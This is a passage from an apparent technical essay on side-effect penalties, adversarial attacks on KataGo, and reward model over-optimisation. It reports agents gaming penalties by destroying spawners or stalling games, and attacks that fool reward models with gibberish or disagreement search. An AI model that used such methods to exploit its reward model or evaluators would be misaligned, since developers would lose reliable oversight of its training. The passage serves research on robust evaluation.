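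Three games aren't enough to separate these explanations, since the Pong catastrophe was both easy to recognise and nearly worthless to the agent. Space Invaders doesn't settle the matter either. The agents may have had something to gain there, because shooting a slit through a barrier and firing from behind it is a possible strategy, but they didn't appear to use it. A better test would have rewarded the Pong agent for entering the zone while the Blocker was running. The reward would have reinforced any entries the Blocker missed, and made no difference if the Blocker recognised them all.

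### When the penalty is exact

The rule in Road Runner was sensible, but it was hard to recognise when the agent was about to break it. Penalties for side effects can fail even when a program calculates them correctly.

A *side effect* is an unnecessary change that an agent makes while pursuing its goal, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. Designers can't list every such change in advance, so they look for a general formula. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divided the problem into two choices. The first is a *baseline state* to compare the world with, and the second is a measure of how far the world has deviated from it:

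total reward = task reward − λ × deviation(current state, baseline state)

One simple measure of deviation is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But once the agent has done anything irreversible, this measure is at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead:

deviation = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

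The sum runs over all N states s of the world. R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. In a predictable world it equals γ^n, where n is the fewest steps from x to s and γ is at most 1. If the agent can never reach s, R(x, s) is 0. With γ = 1, the formula gives the fraction of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

A room with ten vases, each either whole or broken, has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states if we ignore everything else about the room. If the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the 512 states in which that vase is whole, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking two vases gives 0.75, and breaking all ten gives 0.999. The deviation therefore grows with the damage, although the tenth vase adds only about 0.001.

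This penalty uses no human labels or classifier, and a program can calculate it directly in a small enough world, but it still depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a grid world modelled on a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt.

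When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish. Once the customer has eaten the dish, the agent can't reach any state that contains it, and the penalty counts those lost states even though the agent didn't cause the loss. On a scale where 1 means leaving the dish alone and 0 means taking it, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 and the penalised agent scored 0. The researchers had tried eight values of λ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best for each penalty, but none could help, because taking the dish didn't slow the agent down and any positive λ made taking it the better choice.

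The obvious fix is to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the dish in that baseline too, so the agent isn't penalized. But this baseline can also give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Under several versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had already warned that agents might restore the default outcome in this way after achieving their goal.

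Krakovna and colleagues therefore favoured a *stepwise* baseline, which compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last move. The penalty applies to each change once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by reversing the change later.

### SafeLife

A year later, *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) showed the starting-state problem on a larger scale. Its benchmark, SafeLife, builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid and can add or remove living cells. In some levels it earns points for filling in marked squares, and in others for removing red cells. Nearby green patterns are worth no points and break easily. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells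 at random.

The penalty subtracted λ from the agent's reward whenever a cell changed from its starting state and added λ back whenever a cell returned to that state, excluding the agent's own cell and its goals. Wainwright and Eckersley chose it partly because it didn't require simulating the whole environment, but they did not expect it to work well in environments that change by themselves.

In levels with a spawner, new yellow cells cost the agent points even if it stands still. Removing a yellow cell earns λ back, and destroying the spawner prevents future charges. At λ = 0.5, clearing two yellow cells was worth as much as removing one red cell, which was the agent's actual job. These are the averages for the task of removing red cells near spawners:

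| λ | Share of task completed | Steps taken | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

A yellow score of about 0.1 is expected if the agent touches nothing, because random patterns never come out the same way twice. The agent with no penalty therefore left the yellow patterns more or less alone. With λ at 0.5 or 1.0, the agent stayed in the level for almost the full 1,000 steps and destroyed most of the yellow growth. Wainwright and Eckersley report that such agents destroy the spawners rather than let them create new patterns. At λ = 1.5 the agent did almost nothing, another case of the inaction trap.

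The count was correct throughout, so the problem was the choice of measure rather than an error on unfamiliar behaviour. The same count helped somewhat in levels without spawners, where the agent was the main source of change. When the task was removing red cells, using the count at λ = 1.0 reduced damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19, but task completion also fell from 76% to 70%.

The benchmark's official safety score covers only the green patterns, so on that score alone, λ = 0.5 appeared to make the agent slightly safer. Wainwright and Eckersley found the destruction only because they also measured the yellow patterns. The incentive was present in both tasks, but the agents acted on it much less when the task was filling in squares near spawners, where yellow damage stayed near 0.1 up to λ = 1.0 and reached 0.27 at λ = 1.5.

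### Later side-effect penalties

Later work mostly changed what the penalty compares. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, penalized the agent for changing its ability to earn some unrelated reward, compared with doing nothing for one step. On SafeLife levels with spawners, where the task was to fill in squares, their agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent with no penalty and caused 39% of the side effects. An agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned nothing on those levels, but the starting-state penalty was better at preventing side effects in some levels without spawners. Turner and colleagues scored only the green patterns, so their figures don't show what happened to the yellow ones.

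SafeLife has billions of possible states, too many for an exact calculation, so Turner and colleagues trained a network to estimate how much of the unrelated reward the agent could still earn. The better definition therefore again depended on a learned model, which can be wrong about unfamiliar situations.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give an idea of how much worse an agent does with such estimates than with exact values. Their agent earned extra reward for keeping future tasks possible, but only tasks that would also have been possible by default. With exact values, it caused no side effects in three small grid worlds. When a small network estimated the values, it averaged 0.12, 0.22 and 0.53 side effects per episode, compared with 1, 1 and 2 for an agent with no extra reward. The estimates kept most of the benefit, though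 these agents weren't trained specifically to exploit the network's errors.

The same paper found a problem with the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent has to open a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over and break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The penalty counts the broken vase when the agent opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the open door and the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommended comparing with inaction from the start of the episode instead, which rewards closing the door. But such a baseline had also led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Distance from a baseline doesn't distinguish effects the agent should undo, like the open door, from effects it should preserve, like the vase's rescue.

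Choosing a baseline still requires judgement. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) used the stepwise baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of 201 office tasks for language models that use software tools, instead specifies what the user has authorised. Across 11 models, unauthorised side effects occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. An explicit boundary avoids the need to choose a baseline, but someone has to specify what is allowed, which general side-effect penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

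## KataGo: a Go program hardened against one attacker and beaten by the next

After Saunders and colleagues repaired the Road Runner Blocker, the obvious next test was to train a new agent against it for longer. Researchers have run this kind of test several times on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. Its developer patched it against an attacker trained to beat it, and researchers then trained new attackers against the patched version.

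In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo relies on a neural network that estimates each side's chance of winning from a given position. The network is a learned evaluator, like a penalty model, and an opponent can exploit positions that it evaluates wrongly. KataGo's failures are easy to measure because researchers can count lost games without a separate reference score.

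The comparison with learned penalties is weak in other ways. KataGo is an opponent, and its estimates never enter the attacker's reward, which depends only on winning under the rules. That reward has no penalty term, and no KL term keeps the attacker close to ordinary play. A policy trained under a penalty can usually earn some reward by doing the task as intended, whereas the attackers were trained with a fraction of KataGo's compute and were unlikely to win by playing better Go. The results are therefore better evidence about whether a dedicated search can find a flaw than about how often ordinary training would come across one.

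### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo's network takes in a board position and produces a list of plausible moves and an estimate of who will win. Before choosing a move, the program searches by playing out promising continuations and running the network on the positions they lead to. The amount of search per move is measured in *visits*, each of which adds about one position to the tree of continuations. The KataGo network of December 2023 already plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits per move. A single move at 10 million visits takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

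In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker network by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, a method they call victim-play. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights.

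The attacker started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full-strength program, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search visits per move.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The researchers' first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass when it was behind on points under the computer rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

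The researchers repeated the procedure against the patched program, and the new attacker found a different attack. It led KataGo to build a large group of stones in a loop, then surrounded and captured the group. This *cyclic* attack won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Search lowered the attacker's win rate but did not remove the weakness, which makes sense because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

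The cyclic attacker loses to amateur Go players, but it exploits an error in KataGo. The attack is simple enough that a Go expert among the researchers learned it from game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### The first patch

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games began from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won 0 of 50 games against the latest network at 32 visits. Fifty games is a small sample, since an attacker with a true win rate of 6% would still lose all 50 about 5% of the time. But the attacker won only 119 of 2,050 games even when KataGo used a single visit, so the new training worked against this attacker.

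Wang, Gleave and colleagues then resumed training the attacker against the patched networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. KataGo had needed only 32 visits to win all fifty games against the attacker's earlier version. The new version also won 7 of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000 visits. It still used a cyclic attack, but carried it out slightly differently.

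The researchers concluded that a small amount of training on examples of an attack protects well against that attacker, but not against a variation of the same idea. They also noticed that each gain in the attacker's win rate took more computing than it had against the unpatched program. They thought it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, KataGo would require too much computing to exploit.

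### Three stronger defences

A year later, several of the same researchers investigated that possibility in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). They tested three defences and trained new attackers against each.

The first defense continued the training KataGo's developer was already using, for longer and with more positions. Go players online kept finding new cyclic configurations, and the share of practice games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. A further-trained cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which had received a year of this training.

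Another attacker beat the same network without forming a loop. Its training started from an early version of the original attacker, saved before that version had found the cyclic attack, and it won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo needlessly gives this attacker two stones, as if it could capture one back. The recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the *superko* rule forbids, so a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

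In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' post about this work, KataGo's developer suggested that the network is vulnerable to the gift attack because the superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and similar shapes turn up in ordinary games where the gift is harmless. When he changed the superko rule in the network's input for these positions, its predictions stayed the same. The error is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it fairly easily, and the attack becomes much less effective at high visits.

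Training the gift attacker also produced a small case of reward hacking. The set-up cut games off at a move limit and scored the board as it stood, and the attacker began dragging games out to the limit. Tseng and colleagues worried that it would learn to stall in positions that were winning only if the game stopped there. They began counting such games as losses, worth −1, and the share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%. But the worst ordinary defeat was worth −1.35, so stalling was still better than losing badly. When they lowered the value to −1.6, the stalling stopped. A larger penalty was enough because a program can detect a move limit without error.

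In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training data. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% over 200 games, and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 attacker further, against the May 2024 network. After 293 GPU-days, the attacker won 75% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 visits, using a larger, oblong loop. In training, it had never played against more than 1,024 visits.

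The second defence was much more extensive than the first, which involved only a few tenths of a percent of practice games. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained a KataGo network against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new network. KataGo played 18% of its games in each round against the attacker and the rest against itself. At 256 visits, it soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker it trained on. The final network beat all eight earlier attackers, but the ninth, which KataGo never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

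This defence also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. When both networks used 4,096 visits, the undefended one from June 2022 won 66% of its games against the hardened one.

The ninth attacker had developed alongside the defence, so the researchers trained two others that had not. One began from the early version of the original attacker and won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with about 5% of the computing used to train the hardened network. The other began from the finished original attacker and won 91%. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%, and further training had stopped improving them. The defence therefore gave some protection, at least when KataGo searched more deeply.

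The third defence replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, in which each layer combines information mainly from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large loops. Tseng and colleagues used a *vision transformer* instead, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch on games against itself and estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training, and 78% at 65,536 visits after further training.

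That result rules out convolution as the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is KataGo's training through self-play. A program that only plays against itself rarely sees an opponent build a loop, so its training does little to teach it how loops work. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better, since theirs had little training compared with KataGo.

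### Why patches covered so little

Nearly all the attacks that work at high visits are cyclic, and to a human player they are the same attack. The defender only has to capture the small group inside the loop before the attacker captures the loop, and Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can do this virtually every time. KataGo's defense against one loop apparently did not carry over to loops with a different interior.

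KataGo's developer gives a reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Cyclic positions vary in the size of the loop, whether the group inside is alive, and how many empty points each group has left, among other things, and these features combine into an enormous number of cases. Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but they come up constantly in practice games. An attacker will probably find one or two errors among the rare cyclic cases, somewhat arbitrarily, and then specialise in them, because its reward doesn't encourage it to look for more. Patching those errors leaves the others in place.

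The attacker trained against the December 2023 network made almost the same shape in every game, whereas the original attacker's shapes had varied. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that the patches left fewer variations of the attack that worked.

The nine rounds also show that a defence can look good because training happened to produce a weak attacker. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their targets once KataGo used 16 or more visits. If the experiment had ended at one of those rounds, the network might have seemed robust. But the ninth attacker also beat every earlier network, even at 4,096 visits, so Tseng and colleagues believe the weaker attackers had got stuck during training. A related difficulty appears in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), where the strongest of 432 attackers against one defence were mostly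 not the strongest against another.

### What an attack costs

The table shows the main cyclic attacks on KataGo's official networks. Training for the second attacker started from the first, and training for each of the last two started from the second, so the extra training listed for these three excludes the training of earlier attackers.

| Network attacked | Training on cyclic positions | Extra training for the attacker (GPU-days) | Attacker's total as a share of KataGo's training | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
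|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 2,223 | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 | 13% | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 | 9% | 75% |

These shares are Tseng and colleagues' estimates. Wang, Gleave and colleagues had put the first one at 14%.

Hardening did make KataGo more difficult to attack. Counting all training from the first random weights, the attackers of the patched networks took between 1.5 and 2 times as much computing as the original attacker, and none of them won as often. But the computing needed didn't keep rising as the defence continued. The May 2024 network had the most adversarial training, yet its attacker needed the least extra computing of the three. The researchers guess that the previous attacker had been slow because it trained against a long series of practice opponents and used an attack shape that was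 hard to improve. If so, the computing needed for a single attack is a noisy measure of how strong a defence is.

Results from the official networks so far give little support to the hope that more adversarial training would make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of compute. The nine-round defence gives more support, because both independent attackers stalled at high visits. That result is hard to interpret, though, since the original cyclic attacker also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before abruptly finding a strategy that worked at high visits. Tseng and colleagues say they can't tell whether their stalled attackers had reached a limit or would have made a similar jump.

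Across the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Fixing a known attack therefore takes much less compute than finding a new one. The researchers think that if varied attacks could be produced much faster, a defender might be able to train on enough of them to cover the rest. Whether this would work depends on how many separate errors there are. If each attacker reveals only one or two, as KataGo's developer thinks, the number of attackers needed could be very large.

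### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has kept improving at ordinary play. Its training site announced stronger networks in March and April 2026, and training continues on games contributed by volunteers. Later that year, the project released a new network design based on transformers, according to *Transformers Are Here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei.

The most informative recent account of KataGo's robustness is an undated Go Magic interview with its developer, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, because he added many more examples. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved, because some combinations of a large enough loop and the right surrounding groups will still produce an error, and nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all of them.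 He observes that people usually understand the idea after a few examples.

Adding transformer layers to a convolutional network might help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They trained both on games by strong human players. On 24 games supplied by the researchers behind the original attack, the mixed network reduced what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24%. This is a large improvement, but it was measured against the existing cyclic attacker. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost only 2.5% of its games to that attacker before they trained a version of the attacker specifically against it.

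Nobody appears to have published a test of KataGo's 2026 networks against an attacker newly trained to beat them. The networks may be much harder to exploit than the 2024 ones, or a few hundred GPU-days may still be enough to train an attacker that beats them. Their greater strength at ordinary Go doesn't show that they are harder to exploit, since KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the first attacker beat it.

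### Resistance to an attacker and resistance to search

Developers can measure a program's resistance to a known attacker as precisely as they like by playing more games. The May 2024 network won 97% of its games against one earlier attacker and 100% against another. It then lost three games in four to an attacker that didn't exist when the positions meant to harden the network were added to its training data.

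Tseng and colleagues define a separate measure, *training-compute robustness*, for resistance to a search for new attacks. It is the smallest amount of computing that could train an attacker to win a given share of games while using no more search per move than the program it attacks. For a win rate of 50%, this can never exceed the computing used to train the program itself, because a second program trained in the same way would win half the games. For the May 2024 network, the attacker that won 56% of its games showed that the amount is at most 9% of the computing used to train the network.

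Experiments can only lower this ceiling. A successful attack shows that a given amount of optimisation is enough, while a failed one leaves open whether different settings, a different starting point or a longer run would have succeeded. The same is true of a learned penalty. If developers add the latest exploit to the training data and the penalty then catches it every time, they have shown only that it resists that exploit. To learn how much optimisation pressure the repaired penalty can withstand, they have to train another policy against it. Even if that policy finds no way around the penalty, another might succeed with the same amount of optimisation or less.

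## Reward models for language models: over-optimisation and adversarial retraining

Unlike KataGo's attackers, a language model trains directly on its reward model's score, so ordinary training rewards it for exploiting the reward model's errors even if nobody sets out to attack it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far this training can go before the answers get worse in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

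### A reference model in place of people

Such measurements need more human judgements than most researchers can pay for. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. This reference model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the reference model.

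They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model itself. In both cases the reference score rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's score to 0. The curves that fitted best were:

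best-of-n: reference score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: reference score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b are fitted to each set-up. A larger a means a faster early gain, and a larger b means that over-optimisation reduces the gain sooner.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on the number of samples, n. The reference score peaks at d = a/(2b), where the slope of the curve, a − 2bd, is zero. The score at the peak is a²/(4b). The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.2, which are illustrative rather than fitted values.

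| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 196 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes early and the peak is flat. Stopping at 100 samples per prompt or continuing to 60,000 loses only 6% or 7% of the best possible gain. The gain would fall to zero at about 200 billion samples per prompt, which is far too many to draw in practice.

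The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls more gently than the best-of-n curve. At twice its own peak distance, best-of-n has lost its whole gain, while reinforcement learning still has 61% of its peak gain at twice its own. Reinforcement learning is not safer as a result, because it covers much more distance for the same improvement, and a developer can go past the peak just by leaving the run going. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation pressure between methods. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the reference score against the proxy score instead.

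Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes on the data rather than deriving them from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

### Why the reference score falls

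Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and that both follow a bell curve centred on zero. Then

expected true score = proxy score × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true score and N the variance of the noise. If they are equal, half of every point gained on the proxy is real. The policy improves less than the proxy score suggests, but it never gets worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

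Larger reward models and more preference data both reduced the damage from over-optimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstood best-of-1,000 sampling equally well, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. This supports the use of fixed test sets, since held-out error may be a fair guide to which of several reward models built in the same way will better withstand moderate optimisation pressure.

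A larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best reference score at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between the two scores. This result is more reassuring than the one from Pan and colleagues' motorway simulation, where larger networks learned the worse behaviour, but it comes from only two model sizes, both from 2022. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that, unlike theirs, could deliberately manipulate the reward model.

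### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, answering a prompt means choosing from many candidate answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of candidates and allows the policy a KL divergence of K. However cleverly the developer uses the comparisons, the average gain can't exceed

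σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of candidates that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula combines two limits. The first is that a policy that moves by K can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. The second comes from the data. A candidate that never appeared in a comparison offers no expected gain, because the developer knows nothing about it. M comparisons involve at most 2M candidates, about 2pM of them relevant, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies at most σ√(2 log N) above the average. Aouad and colleagues show that, with well-chosen comparisons, a policy can come within a constant factor of the combined limit.

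The first limit matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, where the score grows like a × d, or a√K. The new part is a rule for where to stop. The useful distance is roughly log(pM), so a developer could in principle set the stopping point from the size of the dataset. In the older work, researchers could fit the constants that locate the peak only after over-optimising.

The limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 1, it is about 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, a gain of 37% for 500 times the data. Doubling the data from there would add less than 3%.

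To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reference model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak reference score grew in line with √(log M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, while growth proportional to M or √M fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy, though, the data couldn't distinguish √(log M) from log M.

The tests used best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples and a reweighting of the same samples, not reinforcement learning. They also located each peak with the reference score, which a developer won't have in practice. The formula puts an upper limit on the gain but doesn't describe the loss past the peak. A bell curve makes extremely harmful answers so rare that they hardly matter, so it leaves out the error-regret mismatch, in which one rare and badly misjudged kind of answer determines the result.

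### High scores for gibberish

In these experiments, the answers came from language models that started out writing ordinary text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues removed that restriction in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026). They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to raise a reward model's score, but used a fixed substitution to replace each token of its answer with another before passing it to the reward model. A normal answer therefore arrived as nonsense, and training could explore strings that a language model would not usually write. Training used only the reward model's scores, not its weights, and included no KL penalty.

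The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. Zhang and colleagues had the attacker write eight answers to each of 100 prompts outside its training data, and compared each answer's score with the score of a GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

| Answers | Mean reward | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.48 | – |
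| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Attacker before training | −18.15 | 1.125% |
| Attacker after training | +43.78 | 100% |

The winning answers were repeated fragments of code and of text in several languages. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The response was strings of programming terms, which scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. The same method worked on a second reward model built on Qwen3, which scored 92.9% of the trained attacker's answers higher than GPT-5's.

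The row for random tokens matters most for anyone designing a test. A developer worried about gibberish might well add random strings to the fixed test set, and this reward model would have passed easily. Shortened samples could have been just as misleading. With a different substitution, the attacker's answers scored an average of about +7 when Zhang and colleagues cut them off after 1,792 tokens, but more than +30 at the full 2,048.

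Ordinary training with a KL term is unlikely to produce these gibberish answers. Suppose the starting model gave each token of such an answer a probability of one in ten, which is a high estimate for gibberish. A policy that always produced one particular 2,048-token answer would then have a KL divergence of 2,048 × log 10, or about 4,700. Even at a weight of only 0.05, the KL term would subtract about 236 points of reward, far more than the 26 points the answer gains over GPT-5's answers. A simple check for readable text would also catch these answers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a top-ranked reward model can contain enormous errors, but it does little to show that a policy trained in the usual way would reach these particular ones.

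### Retraining on an attacker's finds

The usual repair is to collect new judgements on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated what this might be worth under reinforcement learning. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final score rises by

b × d × log k

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, again for illustration, a single reward model gives a peak score of 1.8 at d = 4.5. Four stages over the same distance would add 2.5 to that score. This assumes that each new reward model is as good over its own stage as the first was over the first stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test. They also expected the benefit to stop growing at some number of stages.

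An attacker can find the errors before the policy does. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built such a method, Adv-RM, around disagreement between two reward models. They trained a language model to maximise

target's score − λ × second model's score

as long as the target scored the answer above its average for the starting model's answers. Answers below that bar earned much less. They tried values of λ between 8 and 12, which put most of the weight on finding answers that the second model rates very badly. If one reward model likes an answer and another strongly dislikes it, the target is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the answer to find that out.

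Bukharin and colleagues counted the attacker's answers as successes only if the target scored them above average and a reference model scored them about two standard deviations below average. The attacker succeeded on 93% of its training prompts. A policy trained only to raise the target's score, for three times as many steps as gave the best results, met the same standard on 3% of prompts. Most of that policy's answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

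They then attacked three leading public reward models and asked people to judge 50 of the results for each. The attack worked in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, compared with about 20% for over-optimised policies. One model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the largest, with 340 billion parameters, to answers without punctuation.

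A search aimed at errors found several times as many in the same reward models as ordinary training that had run too long. Such a search will show developers weaknesses that many ordinary runs would never reach. If they only watch ordinary runs, they will also miss weaknesses that a longer or different run might still find.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than one of the attacker's. They then retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again, and after two rounds of this the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, but in the test with a reference model their best score was only slightly higher, so the repair mostly postponed the decline. Including the attacks, the repair took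 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as the standard procedure.

On the original RewardBench, a fixed benchmark, the score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, which would give a developer no reason to expect two or three times as much useful training.

Bukharin and colleagues trained a new attacker against each repaired reward model, a test that KataGo's patches repeatedly failed. But every attacker used the same method, searching for answers on which two reward models disagreed, and this can't expose an error that both models share. The attackers' answers were also rather similar. Adding many more than 1,000 of them made the final policies worse, perhaps because the reward model overfitted to them. The gibberish attack doesn't need a second reward model, so it would be a useful independent test of a repaired one.

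### The Hacker and the Auditor

Another approach leaves the reward model's errors in place and trains a second network to detect when a policy exploits them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this network the Auditor. It takes the reward model's internal activations for an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is genuinely good.

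In the first stage, the Auditor trains alongside a Hacker, a language model rewarded for a high score from the reward model and for a high A. As the Hacker finds answers that get past the Auditor, the Auditor trains on them. Some high-scoring answers are legitimate, so Beigi and colleagues select examples that meet two conditions. The answer must score higher than the one people preferred, and its activations must differ from the rejected answer's in a direction unlike the one in which the preferred answer's do.

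In the second stage, they freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on

gated reward = R × A^γ

where R is the reward model's score and γ sets how harshly doubt counts. They used γ = 3 for programming and γ = 2 for their other tasks. With γ = 3 and R = 0.9, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps a reward of 0.66, while one with A = 0.2 keeps 0.007. An honest answer with a mediocre R of 0.5 would earn 0.36 at A = 0.9, far more than the detected exploit.

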